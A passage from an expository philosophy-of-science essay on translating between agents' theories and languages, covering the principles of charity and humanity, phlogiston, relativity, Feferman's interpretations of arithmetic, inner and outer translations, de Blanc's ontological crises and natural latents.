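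Davidson's principle of charity is that we have to count others right in most matters if we are to understand them. We identify what a belief is about partly by the beliefs around it. If someone seemed wrong about nearly everything to do with doors, we would lose our reason to think they were talking about doors. Davidson still allows for errors that we can explain.

In "Reference, Meaning, and Belief" (1973), Richard Grandy proposed a different principle, humanity. He argued that we should interpret people so that their beliefs, their desires and the world are related in much the same way as they are for us. In his example, Paul says at a party that the man with a martini is a philosopher. Paul can see a man who is drinking water from a martini glass and is not a philosopher. The only man with a real martini is a philosopher, but he is out of sight in the garden. We could make Paul's remark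 true by taking it to be about the man in the garden. Grandy prefers to interpret Paul as making an explicable mistake about the man he can see, because Paul had no way of knowing about the other one.

Applied to A alone, the principle of charity favours translating A as B. The principle of humanity favours not-B, because γ had read the sensor without looking at the door, and anyone in that position might guess wrongly. The two principles agree once we include γ's other remarks about doors, because reading "open" as "shut" would make one sentence about the sensor true but many ordinary remarks false.

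On a third view, a translation must preserve errors, and we should decide whether a theory is true only after translating it. The advantage is that translation then preserves people's disagreements. But this view gives δ little help in finding the translation. If γ uses "open" to mean shut, A is not an error, but δ cannot know this before working out what γ means.

### Phlogiston and oxygen

A false scientific theory can also contain discoveries that we want to keep. Many eighteenth-century chemists believed that combustible materials contain a substance called phlogiston and release it when they burn. They thought metals also released it when strong heating in air turned them into a powdery calx. In the 1780s Antoine Lavoisier proposed instead that these materials combine with oxygen.

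*How theoretical terms effectively refer* (Rivat, 2025) includes "phlogiston" among the central terms of successful past theories that appear to refer to nothing real. Such cases support the pessimistic meta-induction, which *Truth and Scientific Change* (Sher, 2017) describes as the argument that most past theories turned out to be incorrect, so present ones probably will too. A translation that saves part of an old theory weakens this argument if the theory's supporters had really got that part right.

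In 1774 Joseph Priestley collected a gas in which a candle burned unusually brightly. He called it "dephlogisticated air", because he thought air without phlogiston could absorb more of it. The gas was oxygen. If the phrase refers only to something that fits its description, it refers to nothing, and even Priestley's report of breathing the gas is not true. If it always refers to the gas in his jar, it refers to oxygen even in purely theoretical passages about air that has lost its phlogiston.

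Philip Kitcher argued in "Theories, Theorists and Theoretical Change" (1978) that the reference of Priestley's term "dephlogisticated air" varies from one use to another. When Priestley describes breathing the gas, the term refers to oxygen, because his use of it stems from his encounter with that gas. When he means the substance left after phlogiston is removed from air, the term refers to nothing. Kitcher uses Grandy's principle of humanity to choose between these readings.

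Pitsiladis and Stefaneas's function f translates whole sentences, so unlike an ordinary dictionary, it can translate "dephlogisticated air" differently in different sentences. But if Priestley uses the same sentence twice at the same stage, with the term referring to different things, f must still translate the sentence the same way both times. Kitcher's approach needs a safeguard, since a translator could choose whichever reference makes each remark true. Translators can guard against this by investigating the event that led to the remark, which they can do without first deciding whether the remark is true.

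Ladyman (2009), in *Structural Realism versus Standard Scientific Realism*, argues that phlogiston theory described the world's causal structure correctly to some extent. Gerhard Schurz proved a theorem that helps to say to what extent. Schurz, in *Preservation of Empirical Success and Intertheoretical Correspondence*, states it for an old theory T and its successor T\*, under four conditions:

1. The theories share a vocabulary for describing experiments and their results. They also share a domain that includes at least two kinds of circumstance, such as heating a metal in air and putting it in acid.
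2. T has a theoretical expression φ with a test in each kind of circumstance, so that φ applies exactly when a certain result occurs. T can therefore predict the result of one test from the result of another.
3. T\* makes the same predictions and uses its own theoretical concepts to make them.
4. Neither theory implies, from the nature of a thing alone, which circumstances someone will put it in.

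The theorem says that T\* then has an expression φ\* that applies to the same things as φ throughout the shared domain. For phlogiston theory, φ is "rich in phlogiston" and φ\* is "electropositive", which means roughly "inclined to give up electrons". In simplified form:

1. According to phlogiston theory, a metal in acid is rich in phlogiston exactly when it forms a salt.
2. According to modern chemistry, a metal in acid is electropositive exactly when it forms a salt.
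3. So a metal in acid is rich in phlogiston exactly when it is electropositive.

The same reasoning works for metals heated in air. The harder part of the proof is showing that a single φ\* works for every test. Condition 3 supplies one theoretical description that goes with positive results and another that goes with negative ones. Schurz then uses condition 4 to prove that each is the negation of the other, so one concept can replace both.

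The proof needs at least two kinds of test, since anyone can invent a hidden cause for a single kind of result. Aristotelian physics had a separate cause for each kind of motion, and Schurz says this is why it has no such correspondence with Newtonian physics.

This reinterpretation preserves what Schurz calls the outer structure of φ, which is how phlogiston-richness relates to what chemists observe. It also preserves the relation between "dephlogistication" and its reverse, because the donation of electrons is reversible too. We keep the claim that some process has the observed effects, but we lose the inner structure, which is the claim that this process releases a special substance from the burning material. Schurz does not match the word "phlogiston" itself with anything.

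Phlogiston chemists believed that dephlogistication had an inner structure, in which something left the metal as it turned into calx. They were therefore puzzled that the metal gained weight. If "dephlogistication" had simply meant the donation of electrons, the weight gain would not have puzzled them, so the two terms are not synonymous. Schurz treats the correspondence between them as a factual claim about the domain where phlogiston theory succeeded. The correspondence supports the truth of the old theory only if the new theory is at least partly true.

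An old expression may also have more than one counterpart. *Structural Correspondence, Indirect Reference, and Partial Truth* (Schurz, 2009) applies the theorem to mass as well as phlogiston. Newtonian mass corresponds both to rest mass and to relativistic mass, which increases with speed. The two are nearly equal at the low speeds where Newtonian physics succeeded, so we can't infer from the theory's successes which of them "mass" meant.

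### Relativity in classical terms

Lefever and Székely (2017), in *Comparing Classical and Relativistic Kinematics in First-Order Logic*, give exact translations between classical kinematics and special relativity. In their version of classical kinematics, all observers agree about how much time passes between two events. Light has the same speed in every direction only for observers at rest in the ether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light. In special relativity, light has the same speed for every inertial observer, meaning one who moves at a constant speed in a straight line. Taken literally, this claim is false in classical kinematics.

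Lefever and Székely nevertheless translate special relativity into classical kinematics so that all its axioms become theorems. They leave numbers, light signals and logical words unchanged, and reinterpret two other notions:

- "Inertial observer" becomes "inertial observer who moves more slowly than light relative to the ether".
- An observer's coordinates become the ones that the observer would work out by sending and receiving light signals, on the assumption that light takes equally long in each direction. The observer's clock also runs slow by the factor √(1 − v²/c²), where v is the observer's speed through the ether and c is the speed of light.

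For example, let c be 1 and v be 0.6, and let a mirror travel 1 unit ahead of the observer. In classical terms, light takes 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 units of time to reach the mirror and 1/(1 + 0.6) = 0.625 to return, for a total of 3.125. The observer assumes that both journeys took the same time and places the reflection halfway through, at 1.5625. Because the observer's clock runs slow by a factor of 0.8, it reads 1.25 at that point. By the same method the mirror is 1.25 units away, so the speed of light comes out as 1. A classical physicist can accept this as an account of what such an observer would calculate.

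In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley compared light travelling in perpendicular directions and did not find the difference they expected from the Earth's motion through the ether. We can add a second mirror to the example, 1.25 units to the observer's side. Light takes 3.125 units of time to reach it and return, so both signals come back together. In relativistic terms, the mirrors are equally far away and reflect the light at the same time, but in classical terms they are 1 and 1.25 units away and reflect it at times 2.5 and 1.5625. Lefever and Székely note that the translation does not preserve simultaneity, distance, speed or time difference.

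Special relativity can be interpreted in classical kinematics, the theory physicists rejected in its favor. Lefever and Székely prove that classical kinematics cannot be interpreted in special relativity. Classical kinematics distinguishes observers by their speed relative to the ether. No definition in relativistic terms can single out some inertial observers from the rest, because in some models of special relativity a symmetry can exchange any inertial observer with any other and leave everything the theory describes unchanged.

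Lefever and Székely add an "ether" to special relativity to make the reverse translation possible. The ether is a class of inertial observers at rest relative to one another, and any such class would do. The enlarged theory is definitionally equivalent to classical kinematics without observers who move at the speed of light or faster. A further translation brings those observers back by rescaling speeds. It turns a speed V into V/(1 + V), where the speed of light is 1, so 3 becomes 0.75. Lefever and Székely say that this step, unlike the use of light signals, has no basis in physical intuition.

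A relativist can make classical kinematics true by reading "the ether" as a label for an arbitrary choice of observers. But Michelson and Morley were looking for a medium with detectable effects, and their experiment depended on the assumption that the arms of their apparatus kept their lengths as it turned. The reinterpretation gives up this assumption, because in the translated classical description an arm of length 1.25 shrinks to 1 when it turns to point in the direction of motion.

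Lefever and Székely describe the move to relativity as discovering that there is no ether and redefining time and space. So the physicists' disagreement involved both a mistaken belief and a difference in how they used words, whereas in the door example it was one or the other.

### An arithmetic that asserts its own inconsistency

In arithmetic, a reinterpretation can preserve all the reasoning in a false theory and still hide its error. We can code proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA) as numbers, so the language of arithmetic has a sentence, Con(PA), which states that no number codes a proof of a contradiction from PA's axioms. PA is consistent, so Con(PA) is true and its denial is false. But PA does not prove Con(PA), because no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency (Gödel's second incompleteness theorem).

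In "Arithmetization of Metamathematics in a General Setting" (1960), Solomon Feferman proved that PA can interpret PA together with the false sentence not-Con(PA). A standard proof combines two cases within PA:

1. If PA is inconsistent, leave the arithmetical vocabulary as it is. Not-Con(PA) is then true as it stands.
2. If PA is consistent, so is PA with not-Con(PA), by Gödel's theorem, which PA can itself prove in this form. PA can then define a structure, with its own "addition" and "multiplication", in which all the axioms of the false theory hold.

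PA proves that one of the cases holds, though it can't prove which, so it proves the translation of every axiom. In fact, the second case holds. Not-Con(PA) originally means that some number codes a proof of a contradiction. Its translation means that some object in the new structure has this property under the structure's own addition and multiplication. The structure contains counterparts of 0, 1, 2 and so on, and further objects that come after all of them. One of those further objects is the code, and it doesn't correspond to any finite proof.

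Feferman also proved that PA cannot interpret PA together with the true sentence Con(PA). Suppose it could. Let U consist of Con(PA) and a finite part of PA strong enough for Gödel's theorem.

1. Interpreting U would require only finitely many axioms of PA. Call them F.
2. A contradiction in U would translate into a contradiction in F. U can prove this, so it can prove that U is consistent if F is.
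3. U includes Con(PA), so it proves that F is consistent.
4. U therefore proves its own consistency. But U is consistent, because everything in it is true, so this contradicts Gödel's theorem.

An agent that accepts only PA can interpret a colleague who adds the false claim that PA is inconsistent, but not one who adds the true claim that PA is consistent. Whether a theory can be interpreted in PA is therefore a poor guide to whether it is true. If the first colleague really expects someone to find a contradiction in PA, the interpretation does not show that this expectation is right, because it gives "number" a different meaning.

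Freire discusses a related case, in which arithmetic is interpreted in a theory of finite sets. In an unusual model of the background theory, a certain undecidable sentence is false but has a "proof", coded by an object that is not an ordinary number. The sentence's translation then counts as a theorem of the set theory. Freire concludes that, relative to this model, the interpretation is not a translation, because it maps a false sentence to a true one.

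### Fixing the observations

A compromise is to require a translation to preserve the truth value of each observation sentence that the agents share. Other sentences only have to keep their entailment relations. δ could then reinterpret γ's theory, but not the claims that either agent can check.

The rule's effect depends on which kind of entailment it uses. With local entailment, the rule allows only maps that preserve every sentence's truth value, maps that send all sentences to truths, and maps that send all sentences to falsehoods. If there is at least one true observation sentence and one false one, the rule allows only the maps that preserve every truth value.

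The rule is more useful with entailment over the specification K:

1. Suppose that γ's hypothesis entails an observation sentence o over K, and that o is false in the actual world.
2. The translation of the hypothesis then entails the translation of o.
3. The translation of o is false, because observation sentences keep their truth values. The translated hypothesis therefore can't be true.

A entails that the door is not open while the sensor reads 0. This is false when someone holds the door open in w, so the rule forbids translating A as a truth. If the only shared observations were the sensor's readings, the rule would allow the reversed dictionary, because a reading alone fits both worlds. In general, a false hypothesis can be translated as a truth under this rule if it is true in some world of K that agrees with the actual world about every observation, and if δ has suitable sentences.

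The mixed rule also handles phlogiston theory reasonably. If the theory includes the claim that metals lose weight when they turn into calx, no permitted translation makes the whole theory true. Schurz's correspondence preserves a part that made successful predictions. But the rule fails in arithmetic if we treat calculations with particular numbers as the observations. PA proves every true calculation and refutes every false one, so Feferman's interpretation preserves all their truth values. Someone who searches for a contradiction in PA will check one number after another without success, but none of these failures refutes the false belief that a contradiction exists, so the rule allows a translation that makes this belief true.

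The sceptical argument about conceptual revolutions applies here too, because observation can depend on theory. Looking at the same jar, Priestley would report dephlogisticated air and Lavoisier would report oxygen. But both could agree to report that "the candle burns more brightly in this gas". Schurz's theorem requires only a vocabulary for reports like this one. That vocabulary may depend on older theories, as long as both sides share them.

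Shared observations are not always so easy to find. Classical and relativistic physicists could both say "The two mirrors reflect the light at the same time", but they understand "at the same time" differently, and Lefever and Székely's translation changes the sentence's truth value in this example. "The two signals return together" keeps its truth value because the translation does not change which objects meet. The mixed rule therefore allows the translation if the observations are only about such meetings, and forbids it if they include simultaneity at a distance.

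The observation sentences need translating too. If γ uses "open" to mean shut, translating γ's "the door is open" into the same words in δ's language makes the translation wrong from the start. δ has to match these sentences by the occasions on which each agent accepts them, as in the first test at the door. I think the mixed rule is a useful check after that, but passing it is not enough to show that a reinterpretation is correct.

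### Changing the interpretation to protect a belief

In *From Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem to the completeness of bot beliefs*, Pavlovic and Pavlovic study what can happen when agents may revise how they interpret their theories as well as the theories themselves. They look at ways to make false statements true, rather than ways to prove true ones. One of their examples is a social network that told its first users that more than half of their friends had already joined, a claim that can become true because people believe it.

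Pavlovic and Pavlovic give two constructions. Both use a language that can describe any process of the kind they consider, including the interpretation of its own descriptions. The first construction concerns processes whose outcome depends on how an agent explains them. They prove that such a process always has an explanation that correctly predicts what will happen if the agent adopts it. As in Gödel's work, the proof uses a description that refers to itself.

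The second construction concerns a process that receives inputs, produces outputs and changes its internal state. For each state, the construction gives the agent an explanation that predicts the next output. When the process changes state, the agent's update rule turns the current explanation into the one constructed for the new state, so later explanations never conflict with earlier ones. Pavlovic and Pavlovic call such explanations testable but unfalsifiable, and suggest that chatbots and other learning systems may arrive at false beliefs of this kind.

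The proofs establish only that the first construction gives an explanation that is right once the agent has adopted it, and that the second gives one that predicts every output correctly. The second may leave the internal state unchecked, and the agent may know that state only through its own explanations. The mixed rule has the same weakness, since it fixes the observations and requires little more than consistency elsewhere. The proofs show that such explanations exist but not that a learning system would find them, and Pavlovic and Pavlovic say they have tested their constructions only on toy examples.

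Pitsiladis and Stefaneas's framework also allows beliefs that become true because an agent holds them, since a world takes the agent's hypothesis and action as input before it assigns truth values. The definition even allows a world in which every hypothesis becomes true as soon as an agent submits it. In the door example, γ could make A true by rewiring the sensor. Then δ would have to give up B, whereas it would have no reason to do so if γ only redefined "open".

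## Agents that cannot express the same things

In the door example, A ("1 means open") had two candidate counterparts in the other agent's language, and the difficulty was choosing between them. Often a sentence has no exact counterpart. Suppose one trader describes the price of a barrel of oil in steps of 10 dollars, and another in steps of 100 yuan. If 100 yuan are worth exactly 15 dollars, "between 500 and 700 yuan" means between 75 and 105 dollars. The dollar trader cannot state this range exactly, because none of the 10-dollar steps begins or ends at 75 or 105.

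Guerdjikova, Piermont and Quiggin (2026), in *Do You Know What I Mean?*, use this example to introduce a theory in which each statement has two translations. The inner translation is the most general statement in the target language that implies the original. The outer translation is the most specific statement in the target language that the original implies. For "between 500 and 700 yuan", the inner translation is "between 80 and 100 dollars" and the outer one is "between 70 and 110 dollars". (Each range includes its lower limit but not its upper one.)

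| Actual price | Original | Inner translation | Outer translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $72 | false | false | true |
| $78 | true | false | true |
| $90 | true | true | true |
| $120 | false | false | false |

If the inner translation is true, so is the original, and if the original is true, so is the outer translation. Neither converse always holds. If the yuan trader reports that the price is between 500 and 700 yuan, the dollar trader can safely believe the outer translation. If the yuan trader instead gives an order to buy only at a price in that range, the dollar trader can safely act on the inner translation.

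Ciocoiu and Nau's partial translations can also replace a stronger statement with a weaker one, as "ancestor" replaced "grandmother". A partial translation can use any weaker statement, but the outer translation must use the strongest of them.

### The three axioms

We found these translations by converting yuan into dollars, but two agents may have no common scale. Guerdjikova and colleagues therefore start from two separate languages, each with its own "and", "or", "not" and implication relation. They treat logically equivalent statements as the same statement. A translation consists of an inner and an outer operation in each direction, and they call it consistent if it meets three axioms. In the axioms, r is any statement of the source language, s is any statement of the target language, and t is a statement the source agent considers certain.

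1. **Galois:** s implies inner(r) exactly when outer(s) implies r.
2. **Approximation:** inner(r) implies outer(r).
3. **Restricted duality:** if r has an outer translation, inner(not-r) is equivalent to "not-outer(r), and inner(t)".

In the first axiom, inner(r) translates r from the source language into the target language, and outer(s) translates s back. Both sides mean that s is at least as specific as r, once in each language. For example, "between 80 and 90 dollars" implies the inner translation of "between 500 and 700 yuan". The outer translation of "between 80 and 90 dollars" is "between 500 and 600 yuan", which implies "between 500 and 700 yuan", as the axiom requires.

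If the agents consider the same possibilities, inner(t) is certain too, and the third axiom reduces to inner(not-r) = not-outer(r). For example, the inner translation of "not between 500 and 700 yuan" is "below 70 or at least 110 dollars", which is the negation of "between 70 and 110 dollars", the outer translation of "between 500 and 700 yuan".

These axioms determine which logical operations each translation always preserves:

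| Operation | Inner translation | Outer translation |
|---|---|---|
| Implication | yes | yes |
| And | yes | no |
| Or | no | yes |
| Not | no | no |

The proof that the inner translation preserves "and" uses the first axiom twice:

1. A target statement s implies inner(q and r) exactly when outer(s) implies "q and r".
2. This happens exactly when outer(s) implies q and also implies r.
3. By the first axiom again, this happens exactly when s implies both inner(q) and inner(r).

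So a statement implies inner(q and r) exactly when it implies "inner(q) and inner(r)", which makes the two equivalent. The proof for the outer translation and "or" is similar.

Both failures occur with the statements "between 300 and 500 yuan", which means between 45 and 75 dollars, and "between 500 and 700 yuan", which means between 75 and 105 dollars. Their inner translations are "between 50 and 70 dollars" and "between 80 and 100 dollars". Joining these with "or" leaves out prices from 70 to 80 dollars, but the inner translation of "between 300 and 700 yuan" is "between 50 and 100 dollars", which includes them. The outer translations of the two statements are "between 40 and 80 dollars" and "between 70 and 110 dollars". A price of 75 dollars satisfies both, although the original statements contradict each other. Translating piece by piece can therefore lose precision that translating the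 whole statement would keep.

### Exact translations and round trips

A translation is exact when the inner and outer translations coincide. In the oil example, this happens when the limits are multiples of 30 dollars (200 yuan), so "between 60 and 90 dollars" translates exactly as "between 400 and 600 yuan". Guerdjikova and colleagues show that the exactly translatable statements form a common language if there are at least two of them.

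They also prove that a statement is exactly translatable if and only if translating it into the other language and back leaves it unchanged. This test works with either the outer or the inner translation. "Between 500 and 700 yuan" fails both ways. The outer translation turns it into "between 70 and 110 dollars" and then back into "between 400 and 800 yuan". The inner translation turns it into "between 80 and 100 dollars" and then into a contradiction, because no complete step of 100 yuan fits between 80 and 100 dollars.

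A mixed round trip is a less reliable test. If we use the outer translation into dollars and the inner translation back, "between 500 and 700 yuan" returns unchanged, because 75 to 105 dollars is the largest range of whole yuan steps between 70 and 110. The same is true of every statement the yuan trader makes, so the outer translation into dollars is conservative, though often inexact.

### Lower and upper probabilities

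Suppose the dollar trader assigns these probabilities to tomorrow's price:

| Price in dollars | Probability |
|---|---|
| below 70 | 0.20 |
| 70 to 80 | 0.15 |
| 80 to 90 | 0.25 |
| 90 to 100 | 0.20 |
| 100 to 110 | 0.10 |
| 110 or more | 0.10 |

The inner translation of "between 500 and 700 yuan" has a probability of 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.45. The outer translation adds the two bands at the edges, for a total of 0.70. The dollar trader can therefore say only that the probability of the yuan trader's statement lies between 0.45 and 0.70. Guerdjikova and colleagues identify these bounds with the lower and upper probabilities that Arthur Dempster introduced in 1967.

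The range arises because the dollar trader cannot divide the bands from 70 to 80 and from 100 to 110. This ambiguity comes from the translation rather than from any hesitation about the market, since the dollar trader has a definite probability for every band and the yuan trader can give the same statement a single probability.

Lower probabilities also don't add up like ordinary ones. The lower probability of "between 300 and 700 yuan" is 0.15 more than the sum of the lower probabilities of its two halves. The extra 0.15 is the probability of the band from 70 to 80 dollars, which is in the inner translation of the whole range but not in that of either half.

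### A joint state space

Someone who knew both currencies could divide prices at every limit that either trader uses, giving bands such as 70 to 75, 75 to 80 and 80 to 90 dollars. Each trader's statements would then correspond to sets of these finer bands. Guerdjikova and colleagues call a set of possibilities that serves both languages a joint state space. "And" corresponds to the overlap of two sets, and "r but not q" corresponds to r's set with q's members removed. The inner translation is the largest set expressible in the target language that fits inside the original statement's set, and the outer translation is the smallest one that contains the original statement's set.

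The main theorem is that a translation is consistent exactly when some joint state space produces it in this way. The theorem applies to complete languages, in which any collection of statements, even an infinite one, has a most general statement that implies all of them and a most specific statement that each of them implies.

To construct the joint state space from a consistent translation, they proceed in three steps:

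1. Define implication across languages. A statement s implies a statement r in the other language when s implies inner(r).
2. Define a state as a set of statements from both languages that includes everything its members imply. For each agent, the state must either settle all of that agent's statements without contradiction or include none of them.
3. Match each statement with the set of states that include it.

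For example, one state includes both "between 70 and 80 dollars" and "between 500 and 600 yuan" and corresponds to the band from 75 to 80 dollars. No state includes both "between 70 and 80 dollars" and "between 600 and 700 yuan", because the first statement implies "between 400 and 600 yuan".

Guerdjikova and colleagues regard the theorem as a justification of their axioms. It shows that agents who translate consistently can be modelled as describing one set of possibilities, even if neither can describe it fully. But we learn very little from the existence of a joint state space, because we can build one for any two finite languages by pairing every possibility in the first with every possibility in the second, as though the agents were talking about unrelated subjects. The resulting translation meets all three axioms but is useless, because every statement that is neither certain nor contradictory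 has a contradiction as its inner translation and a certainty as its outer one.

The axioms also don't settle the dispute at the door, because the obvious dictionary and the reversed one each come from a joint state space. A is true in the same state as not-B in the first space, and in the same state as B in the second.

### Possibilities that one agent has never considered

Early in the Covid pandemic, oil prices briefly fell below zero. Suppose the yuan trader knows this can happen, but the dollar trader has never considered it and treats "below 0 dollars" as a contradiction. The yuan trader says, "The price is below 200 yuan." The inner translation of this claim is "below 30 dollars", which for the dollar trader covers only prices from 0 to 30.

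The original statement has no outer translation, because it allows negative prices and no statement in the dollar trader's language does. Even "the price is at least 0 dollars", which the dollar trader considers certain, rules them out. Guerdjikova and colleagues write \* for the missing translation and treat it as an extra item that every statement implies but that implies no ordinary statement.

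The dollar trader's awareness is now both coarse, because the trader cannot distinguish some prices, and restricted, because the trader overlooks others. Coarse awareness doesn't by itself make anyone's probabilities wrong, but restricted awareness does if the overlooked prices have some chance of occurring, because the trader has divided a total probability of 1 among the remaining prices. For "below 200 yuan", the translation also gives a lower bound on the probability but no upper bound.

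Negation becomes more complicated too. "Between 500 and 700 yuan" still has an outer translation, but its negation doesn't, because the negation includes negative prices. In the other direction, we need the last clause of the third axiom:

1. The outer translation of "between 70 and 110 dollars" is "between 400 and 800 yuan".
2. For the yuan trader, the negation of this is "below 400 yuan or at least 800 yuan", which includes negative prices.
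3. For the dollar trader, "not between 70 and 110 dollars" doesn't include them.
4. The last clause therefore adds "and at least 0 yuan", which is the inner translation of what the dollar trader considers certain.

Even exact counterparts can have negations that are not counterparts. "Below 30 dollars" translates exactly as "between 0 and 200 yuan". Their negations are "at least 30 dollars" and "below 0 yuan or at least 200 yuan".

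In another example from Guerdjikova and colleagues, an English speaker and a Spanish speaker discuss animals that are mammals or lay eggs. Only the English speaker knows about the platypus, a mammal that lays eggs. The Spanish speaker thinks no mammal lays eggs, so in this theory the exact counterpart of "mamífero" is "mammal that does not lay eggs", although a dictionary would give "mammal". Everything the Spanish speaker can say has an exact translation into English, but some of the English speaker's statements have no exact translation into Spanish. For this reason, Guerdjikova and colleagues call the Spanish speaker less aware than the English speaker.

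The example shows that the theory interprets a word by the possibilities its speaker currently considers. I think the dictionary's translation is better here. On first seeing a platypus, the Spanish speaker might well call it a "mamífero" that lays eggs, which would suggest that the word already covered such animals. The theory is more convincing as an account of what a speaker currently has in mind than of what the speaker's words mean.

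### Matching the states of two models

The two languages may also belong to one agent at different times. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent whose goal refers to its model of the world. Suppose the goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, and the model defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model without clearly defined atoms, its goal may no longer have a definite meaning. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis and tries to resolve it by translating the new model's states into the old one's.

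De Blanc considers models with finitely many hidden states. The agent chooses an action, the model moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state, and the new state produces a sensor reading. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives these transition probabilities, and a matrix A gives the probability of each reading in each state. The old model, with matrices T₀ˣ and A₀, and the new one, with T₁ˣ and A₁, must have the same actions and possible readings.

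A map φ turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states. The value of a new state is then the average value of the corresponding old states, weighted by their probabilities. A second map, here called ψ, goes from old states to new ones, though it need not exactly reverse φ. Both maps should let each model predict what the other does:

- Translating a new state with φ, taking an action in the old model and translating the result back with ψ should give nearly the same result as taking that action in the new model.
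- Translating a new state with φ and asking the old model for a reading should give nearly the same reading as the new model.
- Both requirements should also hold with the models exchanged.

This is an approximate form of bisimulation. De Blanc measures the error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for probability distributions P and Q is

D(P ‖ Q) = Σᵢ P(i) log(P(i)/Q(i)).

It is zero when the distributions are the same, and it grows when Q gives a low probability to something that P makes likely. The best maps minimise the total

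Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ),

where D for two matrices adds up the divergences for all the states. De Blanc's printed formula has an extra map in each term for the readings, but the surrounding text supports this version.

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four squares. It can move left or right, and its sensor shows whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc ran a computer search ten times from random starting points, and the best map was roughly as follows:

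| New square | Corresponding old square |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, each with probability of about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The translated goal assigns 1 to square 5 and 0 to every other square, so the agent should still go to the right end. De Blanc adds that translating a state to the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true of the ends but not of the new middle square, which is recovered with probability 0.28 and otherwise almost always becomes one of its neighbours.

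The example is also easy because the goal concerns an end of the corridor. If the agent had wanted to stand in old square 2, new square 2 would have a value of 1 and new square 3 a value of about 0.5. In Guerdjikova and colleagues' terms, new square 2 would belong to both the inner and outer translations of the goal, and new square 3 only to the outer one. De Blanc's average gives the agent a single number to act on, but the number doesn't show that the old goal left open whether new square 3 counts.

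Sharing actions and readings rules out some bad translations. A map that reversed the corridor would predict "left end" when the sensor shows "right end". But the measure of fit can't distinguish between states that play the same role in a model. Suppose the goal is to keep a lamp on in a sealed room, where no action affects the lamp and no reading depends on it. Exchanging "on" and "off" then fits equally well, so the translated goal may be to keep the lamp off.

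De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. It searches for the best available map, but even that map may be poor. Guaranteeing a good one requires stronger assumptions about the models.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give conditions under which one agent's hidden variables are certain to be a function of another's. A hidden or latent variable is something that a model uses to explain observations without including it among them. Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of two observable variables, X₁ and X₂. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, these could be the detailed states of two separate portions of gas in a container. The models have to meet two conditions:

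- **Agreement on observables:** both models give the same probability to every combination of values of X₁ and X₂.
- **Mediation:** once we know the value of a model's latent variable, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so neither gives any further information about the other.

Alice wants to be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she can be sure exactly when her latent also satisfies redundancy, which requires that X₁ and X₂ each determine its value on their own. They call a latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy a natural latent. Temperature is approximately a natural latent, because either portion of gas gives a good estimate of it, and the portions' detailed states are nearly independent once we know the temperature.

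When the conditions hold exactly, a short argument shows that redundancy is sufficient:

1. By redundancy, the value of Alice's latent is both a function of X₁ and a function of X₂.
2. Given the value of Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so these two functions of them are independent too.
3. But the two functions always give the same value, and a quantity that is independent of itself can't vary. Given Bob's latent, Alice's therefore has only one possible value.

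Redundancy is also necessary, because Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent. Given X₁, X₂ adds no information about X₁, so mediation holds. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁, and by the same reasoning it must be a function of X₂. This half of the theorem depends on allowing Bob to use such an unhelpful model. If Alice knew more about how Bob thinks, a weaker condition might be enough.

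The observations also determine the function that translates Bob's latent into Alice's, so the agents cannot choose a reversed dictionary instead. To translate a value of Bob's latent, we can take any value of X₁ that is possible given that value and compute Alice's latent from it. The translation preserves the value of Alice's latent but may lose extra detail in Bob's. If both latents are natural, each is a function of the other.

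The guarantee weakens gradually if the conditions hold only approximately. Let ε_med be the information, in bits, that X₁ and X₂ still share once we know Bob's latent. Let ε_red be the largest uncertainty about Alice's latent that remains after seeing just one of X₁ and X₂. Then the uncertainty about Alice's latent that remains once we know Bob's is at most

ε_med + 2ε_red.

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the bound with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely at first. The coin is tossed 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and the face that came up more often in the first batch is recorded. The bias mediates between the two batches exactly, so ε_med is 0. The first batch determines the majority face, while the second leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about it, mostly from coins that are nearly fair. The bound therefore implies that knowing the bias leaves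 at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority face.

### How noise limits natural latents

Neither variable in the coin example is a perfect natural latent. The bias explains why the two batches resemble each other, but neither batch determines it precisely. Either batch nearly determines the majority face, but the majority face doesn't fully explain the resemblance because it doesn't include how strongly the coin is biased.

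This conflict is common. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* (2026) describes a random bit and a copy of it that has a 1 per cent chance of being replaced with a new random bit. The two share 0.955 bits of information, but no variable that carries information can be determined with certainty from each of them separately, so the two bits have no exact natural latent.

Collecting more data doesn't always help. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) considers two people who each see a long series of rolls of the same biased die. The bias explains everything that the two series have in common. But if we already have one series, adding the other doubles the data and roughly halves the variance of our estimate of the bias. The second series therefore adds about half a bit of information about the bias, however long the series are. Rounding the bias would make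 it easier to determine from one series, but the rounded value would explain less of what the two series have in common.

A looser definition of redundancy allows a latent to be partly random, as long as neither observable adds information about it once we know the other. The online version of *Natural Latents* leaves open whether, when an approximate latent of this looser kind exists, there is also one that the observables nearly determine. Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved that there is, but they withdrew the proof in that version because of a fatal flaw.

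### What shared predictions exclude

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem covers agents who make the same predictions but explain them differently, so it doesn't apply to the agents at the door when they disagree. Let the observables be the sensor's reading, X₁, and the door's position, X₂. At stage 1, γ expects a reading of 1 to go with an open door, while δ expects it to go with a shut one. The theorem also doesn't support reinterpreting a false theory whose predictions about these observables are wrong.

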